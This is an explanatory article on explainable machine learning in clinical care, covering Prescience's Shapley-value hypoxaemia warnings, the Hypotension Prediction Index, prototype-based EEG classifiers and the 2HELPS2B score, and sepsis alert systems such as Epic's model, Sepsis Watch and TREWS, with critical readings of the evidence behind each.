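Patients under general anaesthesia can develop hypoxaemia, a drop in blood oxygen associated with cardiac arrest, infection and delirium. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen saturation continuously but shows a drop only after it has begun. Prescience, a monitoring model built by computer scientists and doctors in Seattle, is designed to warn the anaesthesiologist up to five minutes earlier and to show which factors contributed to the warning. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues described it in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, a 2017 preprint, and published the final paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018.

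### How Prescience makes a prediction

The data came from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals between 2012 and 2014. The hospitals' software had stored minute-by-minute readings from the patient monitor and ventilator, along with drugs, fluids, laboratory results and notes. Lundberg and colleagues counted an oxygen saturation of 92% or lower as hypoxaemia. The World Health Organization recommends intervention below 94% and considers a level below 90% an emergency.

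Before surgery, Prescience estimates the risk that hypoxaemia will occur at any point in the operation. During surgery, it estimates the risk for the next five minutes from 3,905 features, many of which summarise the same signal over different periods. For example, it keeps several running averages of each monitor reading, in which the weight of older values halves every six seconds, every minute or every five minutes. This means it can detect both sudden changes and slow drifts.

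The model is a gradient boosting machine, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their outputs. The real-time version has 1,242 trees and was trained on about 8 million time points. It is a black-box model because a person can follow one tree but not the sum of 1,242. It clearly outperformed a linear model and an earlier method that used only the oxygen readings. The version that makes predictions before surgery was trained on only 42,420 procedures and was just slightly better than a linear model.

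Doctors were treating these patients throughout, so a low score can mean either that the patient is safe or that doctors usually step in before such a patient's oxygen falls. Lundberg and colleagues therefore describe the output as the risk under standard care, not the risk if the doctor does nothing. They hoped the explanations would help doctors notice when a prediction depended on their own actions.

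### How Shapley values divide the credit

Prescience explains each prediction with Shapley values, the feature attribution method on which SHAP is based. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Prescience uses them to divide each prediction among its inputs.

To find one input's share, imagine revealing the inputs to the model one at a time and noting how much the prediction changes when that input appears. The change depends on which inputs the model already has, so the method averages it over every possible order. With *M* inputs, the share of input *i* is

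*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *f*(*S*) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in *S* and typical values from the training data replace the rest. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

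Suppose a model has two inputs, a low tidal volume (the patient is moving little air with each breath) and a high body mass index (BMI). Prescience uses the logarithm of the odds so that the effects of the inputs can be added together. Effects can also be added if they are counted as doublings of the odds.

| Inputs the model has | Odds compared with typical | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
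| Low tidal volume only | 2 | 1 |
| High BMI only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 3 |

There are two possible orders, so each counts for half:

- Low tidal volume: ½(1 − 0) + ½(3 − 0) = 2 doublings, or a factor of 4.
- High BMI: ½(0 − 0) + ½(3 − 1) = 1 doubling, or a factor of 2.

The factors multiply to 8, the full prediction. Shapley values are the only shares that meet four conditions: they add up to the prediction, inputs with identical effects get equal shares, an input with no effect gets zero, and when two models are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the separate models.

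These conditions do not guarantee that an input's share equals the effect of changing that input. In the example, low tidal volume gets a factor of 4, but returning it to a typical value would reduce the model's odds by a factor of 8, from 8 to 1. An anaesthesiologist who read the 4 as the benefit of correcting the patient's breathing would underestimate the change in the prediction by half.

The exact sum has too many terms to compute for Prescience, so Lundberg and colleagues grouped the features derived from each signal and estimated the shares from a selection of terms. This took less than five seconds on their server. To check the results, they used a test similar to the deletion test. They replaced one signal at a time with values from other cases and compared the change in output with the signal's Shapley value. The two agreed well for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² = 0.92) and somewhat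 less well for inspired oxygen (R² = 0.81).

### Reading the display

The paper illustrates the display with a 57-year-old liver cancer patient whose BMI is 34. Purple bars mark factors that raise her risk and green bars mark factors that lower it. Her normal pulse multiplies the odds by 0.75, her low tidal volume by 1.4, her high BMI by 1.9 and all other factors together by 1.2:

0.75 × 1.4 × 1.9 × 1.2 ≈ 2.4.

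The patient's odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are therefore 2.4 times the typical odds, but her probability depends on the typical probability. If the typical chance is 1%, hers is about 2.4%, but if it is 20%, hers is nearly 38%. The anaesthesiologist needs to know the typical chance to judge how urgent the warning is.

The breakdown can still point to something she can do. She cannot change the patient's BMI, the largest factor, during an operation, but she can check why the patient's breaths are shallow.

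She also has to remember that the bars describe associations in past data. Lundberg and colleagues found that predicted risk rose when patients were breathing little oxygen, as expected, but also when they were breathing a lot of it. They suggest the second pattern may arise because patients already at higher risk received more oxygen. If so, a faithful chart would show high oxygen as raising the risk, but turning the oxygen down would be the wrong response.

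A chart of the model's inputs also doesn't show what information the model lacks. When four anaesthesiologists listed what they consider before an operation, lung disease came second and asthma fourth in their combined ranking. The hospital records captured both poorly, and neither was important in the model. A doctor who knows her patient has asthma has good reason to depart from the score, but she has to notice the omission herself.

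Averaging the attributions over many patients showed the model's builders that its pre-operative predictions relied heavily on which of the two hospitals was treating the patient. One is a major trauma centre, whose patients are more prone to hypoxaemia. Knowing which of the two hospitals a patient was in would not help predictions at a third, so an engineer would want to discover this reliance before installing the model there.

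### The test on five anaesthesiologists

Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded cases to five practising anaesthesiologists on a web page. In 198 pre-operative tasks and 523 real-time ones, the doctors used a slider to rate how far the patient's risk was above or below normal. Each doctor had Prescience's help on about half the cases, and the researchers swapped the halves between two groups so that no doctor judged the same case twice.

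| AUC | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

*Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a systematic review by Lopes, Rocha and Guimarães-Pereira (2023), reports the same figures for the published version.

Doctors using the "Prescience" system had an AUC of 0.78, which measures how well they ranked cases by risk, not how many of their warnings would be right. In 2018 the Allen School, the university's computer science school, reported that doctors using the system could correctly predict whether a patient was at risk nearly 80% of the time, which is easy to misread as the share of correct warnings. About a third of the real-time cases in the test preceded a drop in oxygen, and where drops are rarer, a larger share of warnings will be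 false.

Doctors did much better with assistance than without it, but the study cannot show that the explanations caused the improvement. Assisted doctors saw the risk score and the chart together, and no group saw the score alone (the missing control arm described in the previous section). The score could account for all of the gain. A doctor who ignored the chart and always copied Prescience's score would have raised her real-time AUC from 0.66 to 0.81, more than the assisted doctors achieved.

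The assisted doctors also did worse than the model by itself. The preprint concludes that when they moved their estimate away from Prescience's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. It infers this from the AUCs rather than from a count of individual changes, so a few large mistakes could have outweighed many small improvements. But if the chart had let doctors recognise the model's errors reliably, they should have outperformed it. The study had no group that saw only the score, so it can't show whether the chart made the doctors' departures from the model better or worse.

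### The estimate of 2.4 million events

The paper's most quoted estimate is an extrapolation from its real-time results. Lundberg and colleagues assumed that doctors currently anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events while oxygen saturation is still at least 95%, and estimated that Prescience could raise this to 30%. They calculated that doctors would then anticipate about 2.4 million more events across the 30 million operations performed each year in the United States.

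If 15 percentage points equal 2.4 million events, the total is 16 million a year, or roughly one for every two operations. These are episodes, not patients, and they include brief dips to 92%. The starting figure of 15% is an assumption. The increase comes from five doctors who had nothing else to attend to while they judged recordings from two hospitals, whereas an anaesthesiologist in an operating room has a patient to look after. The estimate also leaves out the extra false alarms doctors would have to check.

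A press release from the University of Washington (2018) referred to helping doctors "anticipate and prevent" 2.4 million more cases. The paper says only that a large portion may be preventable, because drugs and settings under the anaesthesiologist's control account for 20% of the risk prediction. That 20% is a share of the model's attributions, so it does not show how many events doctors could prevent by changing those drugs and settings, especially since some of the associations, such as the one with high oxygen, may not be causal.

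### After Prescience

In 2018 the University of Washington said that Prescience was not quite ready for operating rooms, and the preprint had called for trials during live surgery. Later work on predicting hypoxaemia has still used recorded data. *Machine learning-based prediction of intraoperative hypoxemia for pediatric patients* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes models that predict low oxygen in children one minute ahead, which leaves far less time to act. *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a test on data from outside the original setting, but this study was also retrospective.

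*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction* reports a randomised trial of a related task. Anaesthesia clinicians working remotely reviewed surgical patients' records and estimated the patients' risk of death within 30 days and of kidney injury within seven. They were shown a model's predictions in some cases and not in others, at random. The hypothesis, stated in the trial's *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*, was that seeing the predictions would make the clinicians' estimates more accurate. Across 5,071 cases, clinicians who saw the predictions agreed with the model more closely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about the risk of death was 0.75 with the predictions and 0.62 without them. Closer agreement does not show that clinicians followed the model in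 the right cases. The trial also cannot isolate the effect of an explanation, because it compared having a model with having none.

Eight years after Prescience, it is still unclear whether explanations improve the outcomes of surgery. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) searched the literature up to March 2026 and found no prospective trial that had directly compared AI with explanations to AI alone on those outcomes. It also points out that doctors already use devices whose workings they cannot inspect, such as monitors of anaesthetic depth, when there is enough evidence that the devices help.

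### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) is an opaque commercial model that has reached operating rooms. It analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave and gives a score from 0 to 100. A high score warns that mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, is likely to fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* cites AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97, reported by HPI's developers, for predictions five to fifteen minutes ahead.

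Critics argue that the index adds little to the blood pressure already on the monitor. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 patients in which the index rose as the current pressure fell, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between them. Alarms and the AUC both depend on how a score ranks moments by risk, so if two scores rank them almost identically, an alarm at an HPI of 85 will usually sound when an ordinary alarm at some fixed pressure would have.

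The critics attribute this to the choice of training data. The developers defined hypotensive events as pressures below 65 mmHg and non-events as pressures above 75 mmHg, and left out the range between. A reading of 70 would then appear in the training data only before an event. The model could learn to predict an event from a reading of 70, although a real patient may stay at 70 without getting worse. Prescience's test also left out borderline outcomes, but every case in it began with ten minutes at a saturation of 95% or more, so the current reading revealed much less about the outcome.

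The main evidence in defence of the index comes from results in patients. The meta-analysis *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* pooled nine studies and found significantly less hypotension, measured by depth and duration combined, among 364 patients treated with HPI guidance than among 364 who received usual care. It also reported an AUC of 0.89 across seven studies. Lopes and colleagues describe a randomised trial of 68 patients in which the median time in hypotension was 8.0 minutes with the warning system and 32.7 minutes without it. A defender could also argue that a correlation of 0.99 over the whole range of pressures may hide useful differences near the alarm threshold.

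These results show that using the index can reduce hypotension, but not that its predictions are better than a pressure alarm. In the 99-patient trial in *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, the HPI group also followed a treatment protocol, while the control group received standard care. The HPI group had less hypotension, but also more high blood pressure, and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. Treating everyone earlier, at a higher pressure, could produce the same pattern. A trial of 214 patients found no reduction in hypotension. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, that trial's investigators thought that anaesthesiologists might not have followed the alerts because the warnings came too late or the treatment algorithm was complex, or might simply have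 ignored them.

A fairer test would compare the index with a simple blood pressure alarm. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) designed this comparison in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, using the time from alert to event, the share of alerts that were true and the share of events missed.

An on-screen explanation might not have exposed the problem. The index uses 23 measurements from the pressure wave, and many of them may rise and fall with blood pressure. Wang and colleagues warn that SHAP can divide importance arbitrarily among inputs that carry the same information. A chart might therefore have shown small contributions from many technical features, making the index look more sophisticated than it was. If the chart had instead shown low blood pressure as the main contributor, an anaesthesiologist would probably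 have accepted that as a sensible reason to expect hypotension.

Even if the HPI's score were correctly attributed to current pressure, that would not prove that the index was redundant. Prescience also relies most on current oxygen readings, yet Lundberg and colleagues ran it on the same cases as the earlier method that used those readings alone and found that Prescience predicted better. For the HPI, a plot of the score against current pressure showed that the score was a mirror image of the pressure. Anyone with the recorded data could have drawn that plot without examining the model's inner workings.

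## Seizure patterns in intensive care

Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions. Neurologist Aaron Struck says in *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures* (UW School of Medicine and Public Health) that more than 75% of the time, doctors cannot detect a seizure by watching the patient. Hospitals therefore use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that seizures occur in 20% of severely ill patients who have EEG monitoring because of an altered mental state. Each additional hour of seizures raises the risk of permanent disability or death.

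A routine EEG lasts 20 to 40 minutes and can miss seizures that come and go. Continuous EEG runs for a day or more and detects more of them, but it is less clear that patients live longer as a result. The review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial in which 364 patients had either 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizure activity, but mortality at six months was similar in the two groups.

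Someone also has to read those hours of recording, and many hospitals have no specialist on duty at night. Barnett and colleagues built ProtoPMed-EEG to help less specialised staff classify 50-second stretches of EEG. It explains each prediction by showing similar recordings from earlier patients.

### Patterns that experts disagree about

A full seizure is often easy to recognise on an EEG. Seizure-like patterns are harder to recognise, occur in nearly 40% of monitored patients, and can also harm the brain if they persist. Periodic discharges are sharp waves that repeat at nearly regular intervals. Rhythmic delta activity consists of slow, uniform waves at 0.5 to 4 per second. Either can be lateralised (on one side of the brain) or generalised (on both), which makes four patterns. ProtoPMed-EEG uses six labels: these four patterns, "seizure", and "other", which includes normal recordings.

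Many neurologists think these patterns lie on a continuum with seizures, so some recordings fall between two labels. The choice of label affects treatment, because a doctor may give ordinary antiseizure drugs for a milder pattern and keep riskier anaesthetic drips for the most harmful ones.

In Barnett and colleagues' dataset, 124 raters from 18 centres labelled recordings from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Two raters chose the same label only 52% of the time on average, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.42. Raters agreed with the majority 65% of the time. Agreement was higher, at 70.5%, among the five reviewers in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, but about 80% of the recordings in that study had no epileptic abnormality, which makes agreement easier.

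Barnett and colleagues used the raters' majority vote as the correct answer, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with that majority. They acknowledge that other raters might have produced different labels.

### A risk score added up by hand

In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) developed 2HELPS2B, a seizure risk score that doctors can calculate without a computer. The name is a mnemonic for the score's six items. A doctor looks for five of them in the EEG and takes the sixth from the patient's history.

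| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| **2H**: a periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 per second (generalised rhythmic delta activity does not count) | 1 |
| **E**: isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| **L**: lateralised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta activity, or independent periodic discharges on both sides | 1 |
| **P**: "plus" features, meaning extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
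| **S**: an earlier seizure | 1 |
| **2B**: brief rhythmic discharges that may be very short seizures | 2 |

The medical calculator QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score* gives the risk of a seizure within 72 hours as 5% for a score of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3, 73% for 4, 88% for 5 and more than 95% for 6 or 7. These figures fit the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(3 − score)),

so each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

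Suppose a woman with a head injury had a convulsion in the ambulance (1 point). The first hour of her EEG shows lateralised periodic discharges (1 point) at 2.5 per second (1 point) and none of the other items. Her score is 3 and her seizure risk is 50%. Struck (2020) recommends at least 24 hours of recording for a score of 2 or more. With a score of 0, an hour would have been enough.

Her doctor can check every step and see what would change the result. If the discharges had come once a second, the score would have been 2 and the risk 27%. But the score's accuracy depends on how someone reads the EEG, and a colleague who thought the same discharges were generalised would also give a score of 2. Medical Xpress' *2HELPS2B model identifies seizure risk in critically ill* (2017) gives the score's AUC as 0.819, based on 5,427 recordings. This is not comparable with the AUCs of ProtoPMed-EEG,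 because 2HELPS2B predicts later seizures from patterns that a person has identified, while ProtoPMed-EEG identifies the patterns.

### "This EEG looks like that EEG"

ProtoPMed-EEG starts with a feature extractor, a deep neural network that turns a recording into a list of numbers. According to an earlier preprint of the study, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), the network splits the 50-second recording into five 10-second pieces and produces 255 numbers for each, or 1,275 in total. Mathematically, this list is a direction in a 1,275-dimensional space called the latent space.

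The model also stores 45 prototypes, which are recordings from past patients in the same numerical form. Each of the six labels has five prototypes. The other 15 are dual-class prototypes, one for each pair of labels, and represent recordings that fall between the two. During training, the algorithm first adjusts the prototypes freely and then replaces each with the most similar real recording that at least 20 experts have labelled, so a clinician can look at the actual EEG behind each prototype.

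To classify a new recording **x**, the model measures the angle *θ* between its list of numbers and each prototype **p**:

similarity = cos *θ* = (**x** · **p**) / (‖**x**‖ ‖**p**‖).

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each prototype also has an affinity for each label, a weight learned in training. A seizure prototype usually has a positive affinity for "seizure" and a negative one for the other labels. The model multiplies each prototype's similarity by its affinity for each label, adds the results for each label to get six class scores, and converts these into probabilities that sum to 1.

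The full display shows the clinician the three nearest prototypes and their part in the calculation. In one example from the 2024 paper, the model predicts lateralised periodic discharges:

| Prototype | Similarity | Affinity for the predicted label | Contribution to its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second nearest | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third nearest | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

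The nearest prototype is about 24 degrees from the new recording and the third about 41 degrees. The third still contributes most because its affinity is higher, so a clinician who looked only at the closest match would miss the largest of the three contributions.

Dual-class prototypes can add information that a label leaves out. Barnett and colleagues found that slow lateralised periodic discharges usually match prototypes of that class alone, while faster ones tend to match prototypes halfway between that class and seizure. Faster discharges are more harmful, so a match with a halfway prototype may be a reason to treat more aggressively.

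### What "perfect fidelity" covers

Barnett and colleagues say that these explanations have perfect fidelity (complete faithfulness) because the contributions on the screen are terms in the sum that produced the prediction. Post hoc methods such as SHAP do not guarantee this.

The claim is correct for the steps after the feature extractor, although the display shows only three of the 45 terms. The feature extractor is a black box. The screen shows that two recordings are 24 degrees apart, but not whether they are close because of the discharges' rate, their height or an electrical fault common to both. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have to infer how much such qualities matter.

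The main objection to prototype explanations is that recordings can be close together in the latent space without looking alike to a neurologist. The explanation would then faithfully describe a comparison that means little to her.

Barnett and colleagues tested the latent space by finding the ten nearest neighbours of each test recording and counting how many had the same majority label. On average, 71% did, compared with 65% for the black-box model SPaRCNet. For seizures, the figure was only 31%, compared with 23% for SPaRCNet, partly because seizures were rare in the data. The test does not measure whether neighbours look alike. Recordings with the same label can look quite different, and a clinician has to compare their appearance when deciding whether to accept a match.

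### Whether the matches look alike to neurologists

In a later study, *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) put the question to neurologists directly, but for a different task, detecting the brief abnormal discharges between seizures that doctors use to diagnose epilepsy. Their model, ProtoEEG-kNN, compares a one-second recording with all 12,411 recordings in its training set rather than with a small set of prototypes. It finds the ten most similar and averages their labels. If the experts' votes on those ten average 80% in favour of a discharge, the prediction is 0.8.

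Its measure of similarity includes the signal's range, variance and mix of frequencies, three properties that neurologists helped choose. It also gives more weight to the sensors where the discharge appears, because neurologists consider the discharge's location as well as its shape.

Five EEG specialists each looked at 100 recordings and ranked four possible matches for each one, without knowing where the matches came from. Three of the matches came from different models, and the fourth was a random recording with the same label.

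| Source of the match | AUC of the model | Share of rankings in which its match came first |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 0.876 | 47% |
| Deep kNN, an earlier nearest-neighbour method | 0.805 | 37% |
| Random recording with the same label | – | 10% |
| EEG-ProtoPNet, a network with learned prototypes | 0.866 | 5% |

EEG-ProtoPNet was nearly as accurate as ProtoEEG-kNN, and it used its matches in its calculation, as ProtoPMed-EEG does. Yet specialists ranked random matches first twice as often as its matches. Accuracy and faithfulness evidently do not guarantee that specialists will find the matches similar. ProtoPMed-EEG may do better, since it was trained on longer recordings with more repetitive patterns, but Barnett and colleagues did not run a similar blinded test. They published the nearest neighbours of every prototype so that experts could judge for themselves.

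Tang and colleagues' result is also limited because they used only recordings in which at least three-quarters of the annotators had seen a discharge, and they did not test whether better matches lead to better diagnoses.

Other researchers have also concluded that similarity needs its own test. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which applies prototypes to heart traces, argues that human judgements of similarity "must be measured per-model". Its seven raters, all final-year medical students, saw only cases that the models had classified correctly, so the study cannot show whether a poor match would alert a doctor to a wrong prediction. *Between patterns and predictions* describes a prototype display that retrieves EEGs from similar patients, and calls for a prospective comparison with clinicians' judgement before anyone uses it in care.

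ProtoPMed-EEG leaves the frequency, side and location of periodic and rhythmic patterns implicit, but *GROND* describes software that estimates them. A neurologist can check a statement such as "discharges at 1.5 per second on the left" against the trace with a ruler. The frequency and side are also inputs to 2HELPS2B.

### Accuracy against the black box

Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) introduced SPaRCNet, the black-box model in the comparison, in *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*. The review *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting* calls SPaRCNet the current standard for detecting seizures in critical-care EEG. Barnett and colleagues ran both models on 35,740 recordings from patients not in the training data.

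| AUC | ProtoPMed-EEG | SPaRCNet |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Lateralised periodic discharges | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Generalised periodic discharges | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Lateralised rhythmic delta activity | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Generalised rhythmic delta activity | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Weighted average | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Barnett and colleagues describe the improvement as statistically significant, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether they sample recordings or patients. ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher average AUC in every random sample of recordings, but in 77% of random samples of patients. Sampling patients is the better guide to how the models would perform on new patients, because the test set has only 761 patients and recordings from the same person resemble each other. The patient-level result supports the conclusion that the interpretable model was about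 as accurate as the black box, and perhaps slightly better.

ProtoPMed-EEG was also built from SPaRCNet, the model it was compared with. Its feature extractor is SPaRCNet without the final layer, and it started from SPaRCNet's trained weights. It was then trained further and used 50 seconds of EEG, whereas SPaRCNet was designed for 10. The extra training or the longer recording could account for the small gain. The comparison shows that engineers could replace the last step of a good black box with prototypes and lose no measurable accuracy, but not that they could have done without the black box. The wider claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate comes up again in the section on weighing explanation against accuracy.

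For seizures, Barnett and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged recordings that are seizures, averaged over all thresholds. Unlike the AUC, it reflects how rare seizures are. It was 0.25 for ProtoPMed-EEG and 0.19 for SPaRCNet.

ProtoPMed-EEG's average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85 at a second hospital, Brigham and Women's, where ten experts had labelled 1,500 recordings from 327 patients. The "other" class made up 60% of these recordings, compared with 22% of the original data. Barnett and colleagues resampled the new recordings to match the original mix, so the mix alone should not explain the fall, but differences in patients, equipment or raters might. They give no figure for SPaRCNet there, so it is unclear whether the prototypes made the model more or less robust to the change of hospital.

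Much of this evidence comes from the same people. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and prominent critic of black-box models in high-stakes decisions, and the neurologist Brandon Westover co-authored the papers on 2HELPS2B, ProtoPMed-EEG and ProtoEEG-kNN. A separate group in Japan had more mixed results. In *Reasoning Visualization for Critical Care EEG Classification with Prototypical Part Networks*, Bingo, Yano and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without a prototype layer on recordings from critically ill patients. The layer raised overall accuracy from 52.2% to 55.6% but lowered the share of seizures detected from 40.7% to 35.5%. A more conventional prototype design detected only 20.4% of seizures.

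Bingo and colleagues suggest that seizures have no consistent form over time. Periodic discharges repeat, so a stored example, or prototype, of one resembles the next, but a seizure changes as it develops and varies between patients. If they are right, prototypes work least well for seizures, the most important pattern. They gave every label the same number of prototypes but think seizures may need more.

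### The test on eight clinicians

Barnett and colleagues tested whether ProtoPMed-EEG helps people who are not EEG experts. Eight of the 13 people they invited completed the study. The group included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from neurology, dermatology and stroke medicine. After basic training, participants classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. Five started without help and three started with it.

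With the model's help, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and the average time per decision rose from 25 to 32 seconds. All eight participants improved, with the smallest gain from 56% to 67% and the largest from 41% to 80%. The share of seizures they recognised rose from 45% to 65%, so they still missed about one in three. The Duke University press release *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives* (Kingery, 2024) says that the model "almost doubles" accuracy, but accuracy rose by about half.

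Practice explains little of the improvement. People who had help in the second round scored 27 percentage points higher with it on average, and those who had it in the first round scored 20 points higher. All seven participants who answered a survey felt they had become better at identifying patterns after the assisted round, but this is harder to confirm. Those who had already done that round scored 49% without help, compared with 46% for those who had not, a difference that means little in groups of three and five.

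The assisted screen showed a bar chart of the model's predictions next to one matching prototype. It omitted the similarity and affinity figures that the claim of perfect fidelity is based on. No group saw the bar chart alone, so the study lacks the control arm described earlier. Barnett and colleagues also don't report the model's own accuracy on the 100 recordings. If participants had chosen the tallest bar each time, they might have scored higher than 71%, just as the anaesthesiologists would have scored higher by copying Prescience.

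The recordings were also unusually clear, because Barnett and colleagues chose ones on which the expert raters largely agreed. This gave them reliable correct answers but left out the ambiguous cases, where a second opinion is valuable. Agreement between participants rose from 47% to 62% with the model's help, but that would happen if they all followed the same advice, even if it was wrong.

Kingery adds that participants did better than people who had used a similar black-box model "in a previous study", but does not name that study. Differences in the participants or the recordings could easily explain the gap. None of the later studies described here compares clinicians who see matching cases with clinicians who see only the prediction. Barnett and colleagues' interface would only need to hide the prototype from half of the participants to allow that comparison.

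## Sepsis and deterioration alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, but no single test confirms the diagnosis, so doctors often have to decide whether to treat based on incomplete evidence.

Clinicians tested Prescience and ProtoPMed-EEG on recorded cases, but sepsis models have run on live patients in American hospitals for years. Three of these models reached clinicians in different ways. Epic Systems supplies hospitals with a model whose formula it keeps private. Duke University Hospital had nurses pass its model's warnings on to doctors. Johns Hopkins sends alerts directly to the treating clinician and marks the readings that contributed most to them.

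### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic builds its sepsis model into the electronic health record software it supplies to hospitals. More than half of American hospitals use it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital chooses the threshold for an alert.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes the model as a penalised logistic regression. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and the penalty keeps the weights small during training. Anyone who had the weights could follow the arithmetic, so the model is opaque only because Epic owns the formula.

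Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documentation. A score this weak deserves little trust, however a hospital presents it. The study compared scores with patients' records and did not examine what clinicians saw on the screen or how they handled the alerts.

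Part of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which he considers imprecise. A chart of the readings behind one patient's score would not have revealed that definition. Later research found the model also performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, so a hospital can't assume accuracy measured elsewhere applies to its own wards.

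### Sepsis Watch

Duke's Sepsis Watch, a deep neural network, estimates every hour how likely each patient in the emergency department is to meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) describes how that estimate reaches a doctor. An application shows each patient as a coloured card: black for patients who already meet the definition, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. The application does not explain why a patient's card has a particular colour. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watch the cards remotely. For a black or red card, a nurse reads the patient's record and phones the emergency doctor in charge. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse makes sure that staff order and complete the standard tests and treatments.

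Sandhu interviewed seven of the doctors and eight of the nurses, beginning four months after the launch. The interviews covered trust and working routines, and the study did not measure alert accuracy or patient outcomes. Both groups said they lacked the knowledge to judge the model's validity. The nurses came to trust it because they saw it correctly identify patients with sepsis and because the project team showed them its results. The doctors trusted it less. They remembered patients it had missed and false alarms caused by other illnesses, and they wanted feedback on cases it had caught that they had missed.

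One doctor noticed a pattern in the model's alerts. An hour after the doctor ordered blood cultures for a patient, a nurse would phone to say that the patient was at high risk. The doctor thought the order itself had helped trigger the alert. If so, the alert partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion, since doctors order blood cultures when they suspect an infection. An attribution could have confirmed this.

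The nurses also had trouble without explanations, because they could not answer when doctors asked why a patient who did not look septic was high risk. Some nurses waited for more results to appear in the record before they phoned, which used up part of the warning time. Even so, doctors who distrusted an alert said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

Four of the 15 interviewees had helped develop the programme, and several of the study's authors are inventors of the model, which may have made the findings more favourable.

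### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) alerts the treating clinician directly and gives a partial explanation. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the page that opens in the patient's record. It lists the measurements the model used, with their values, and stars the most important ones. The software identifies these by replacing one value at a time with the population average and measuring how much the predicted risk changes.

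This is a simpler form of feature attribution than the Shapley values in Prescience, because it tests each input only when all the others are present. If either of two readings is enough to keep the sepsis risk high, both may go without a star.

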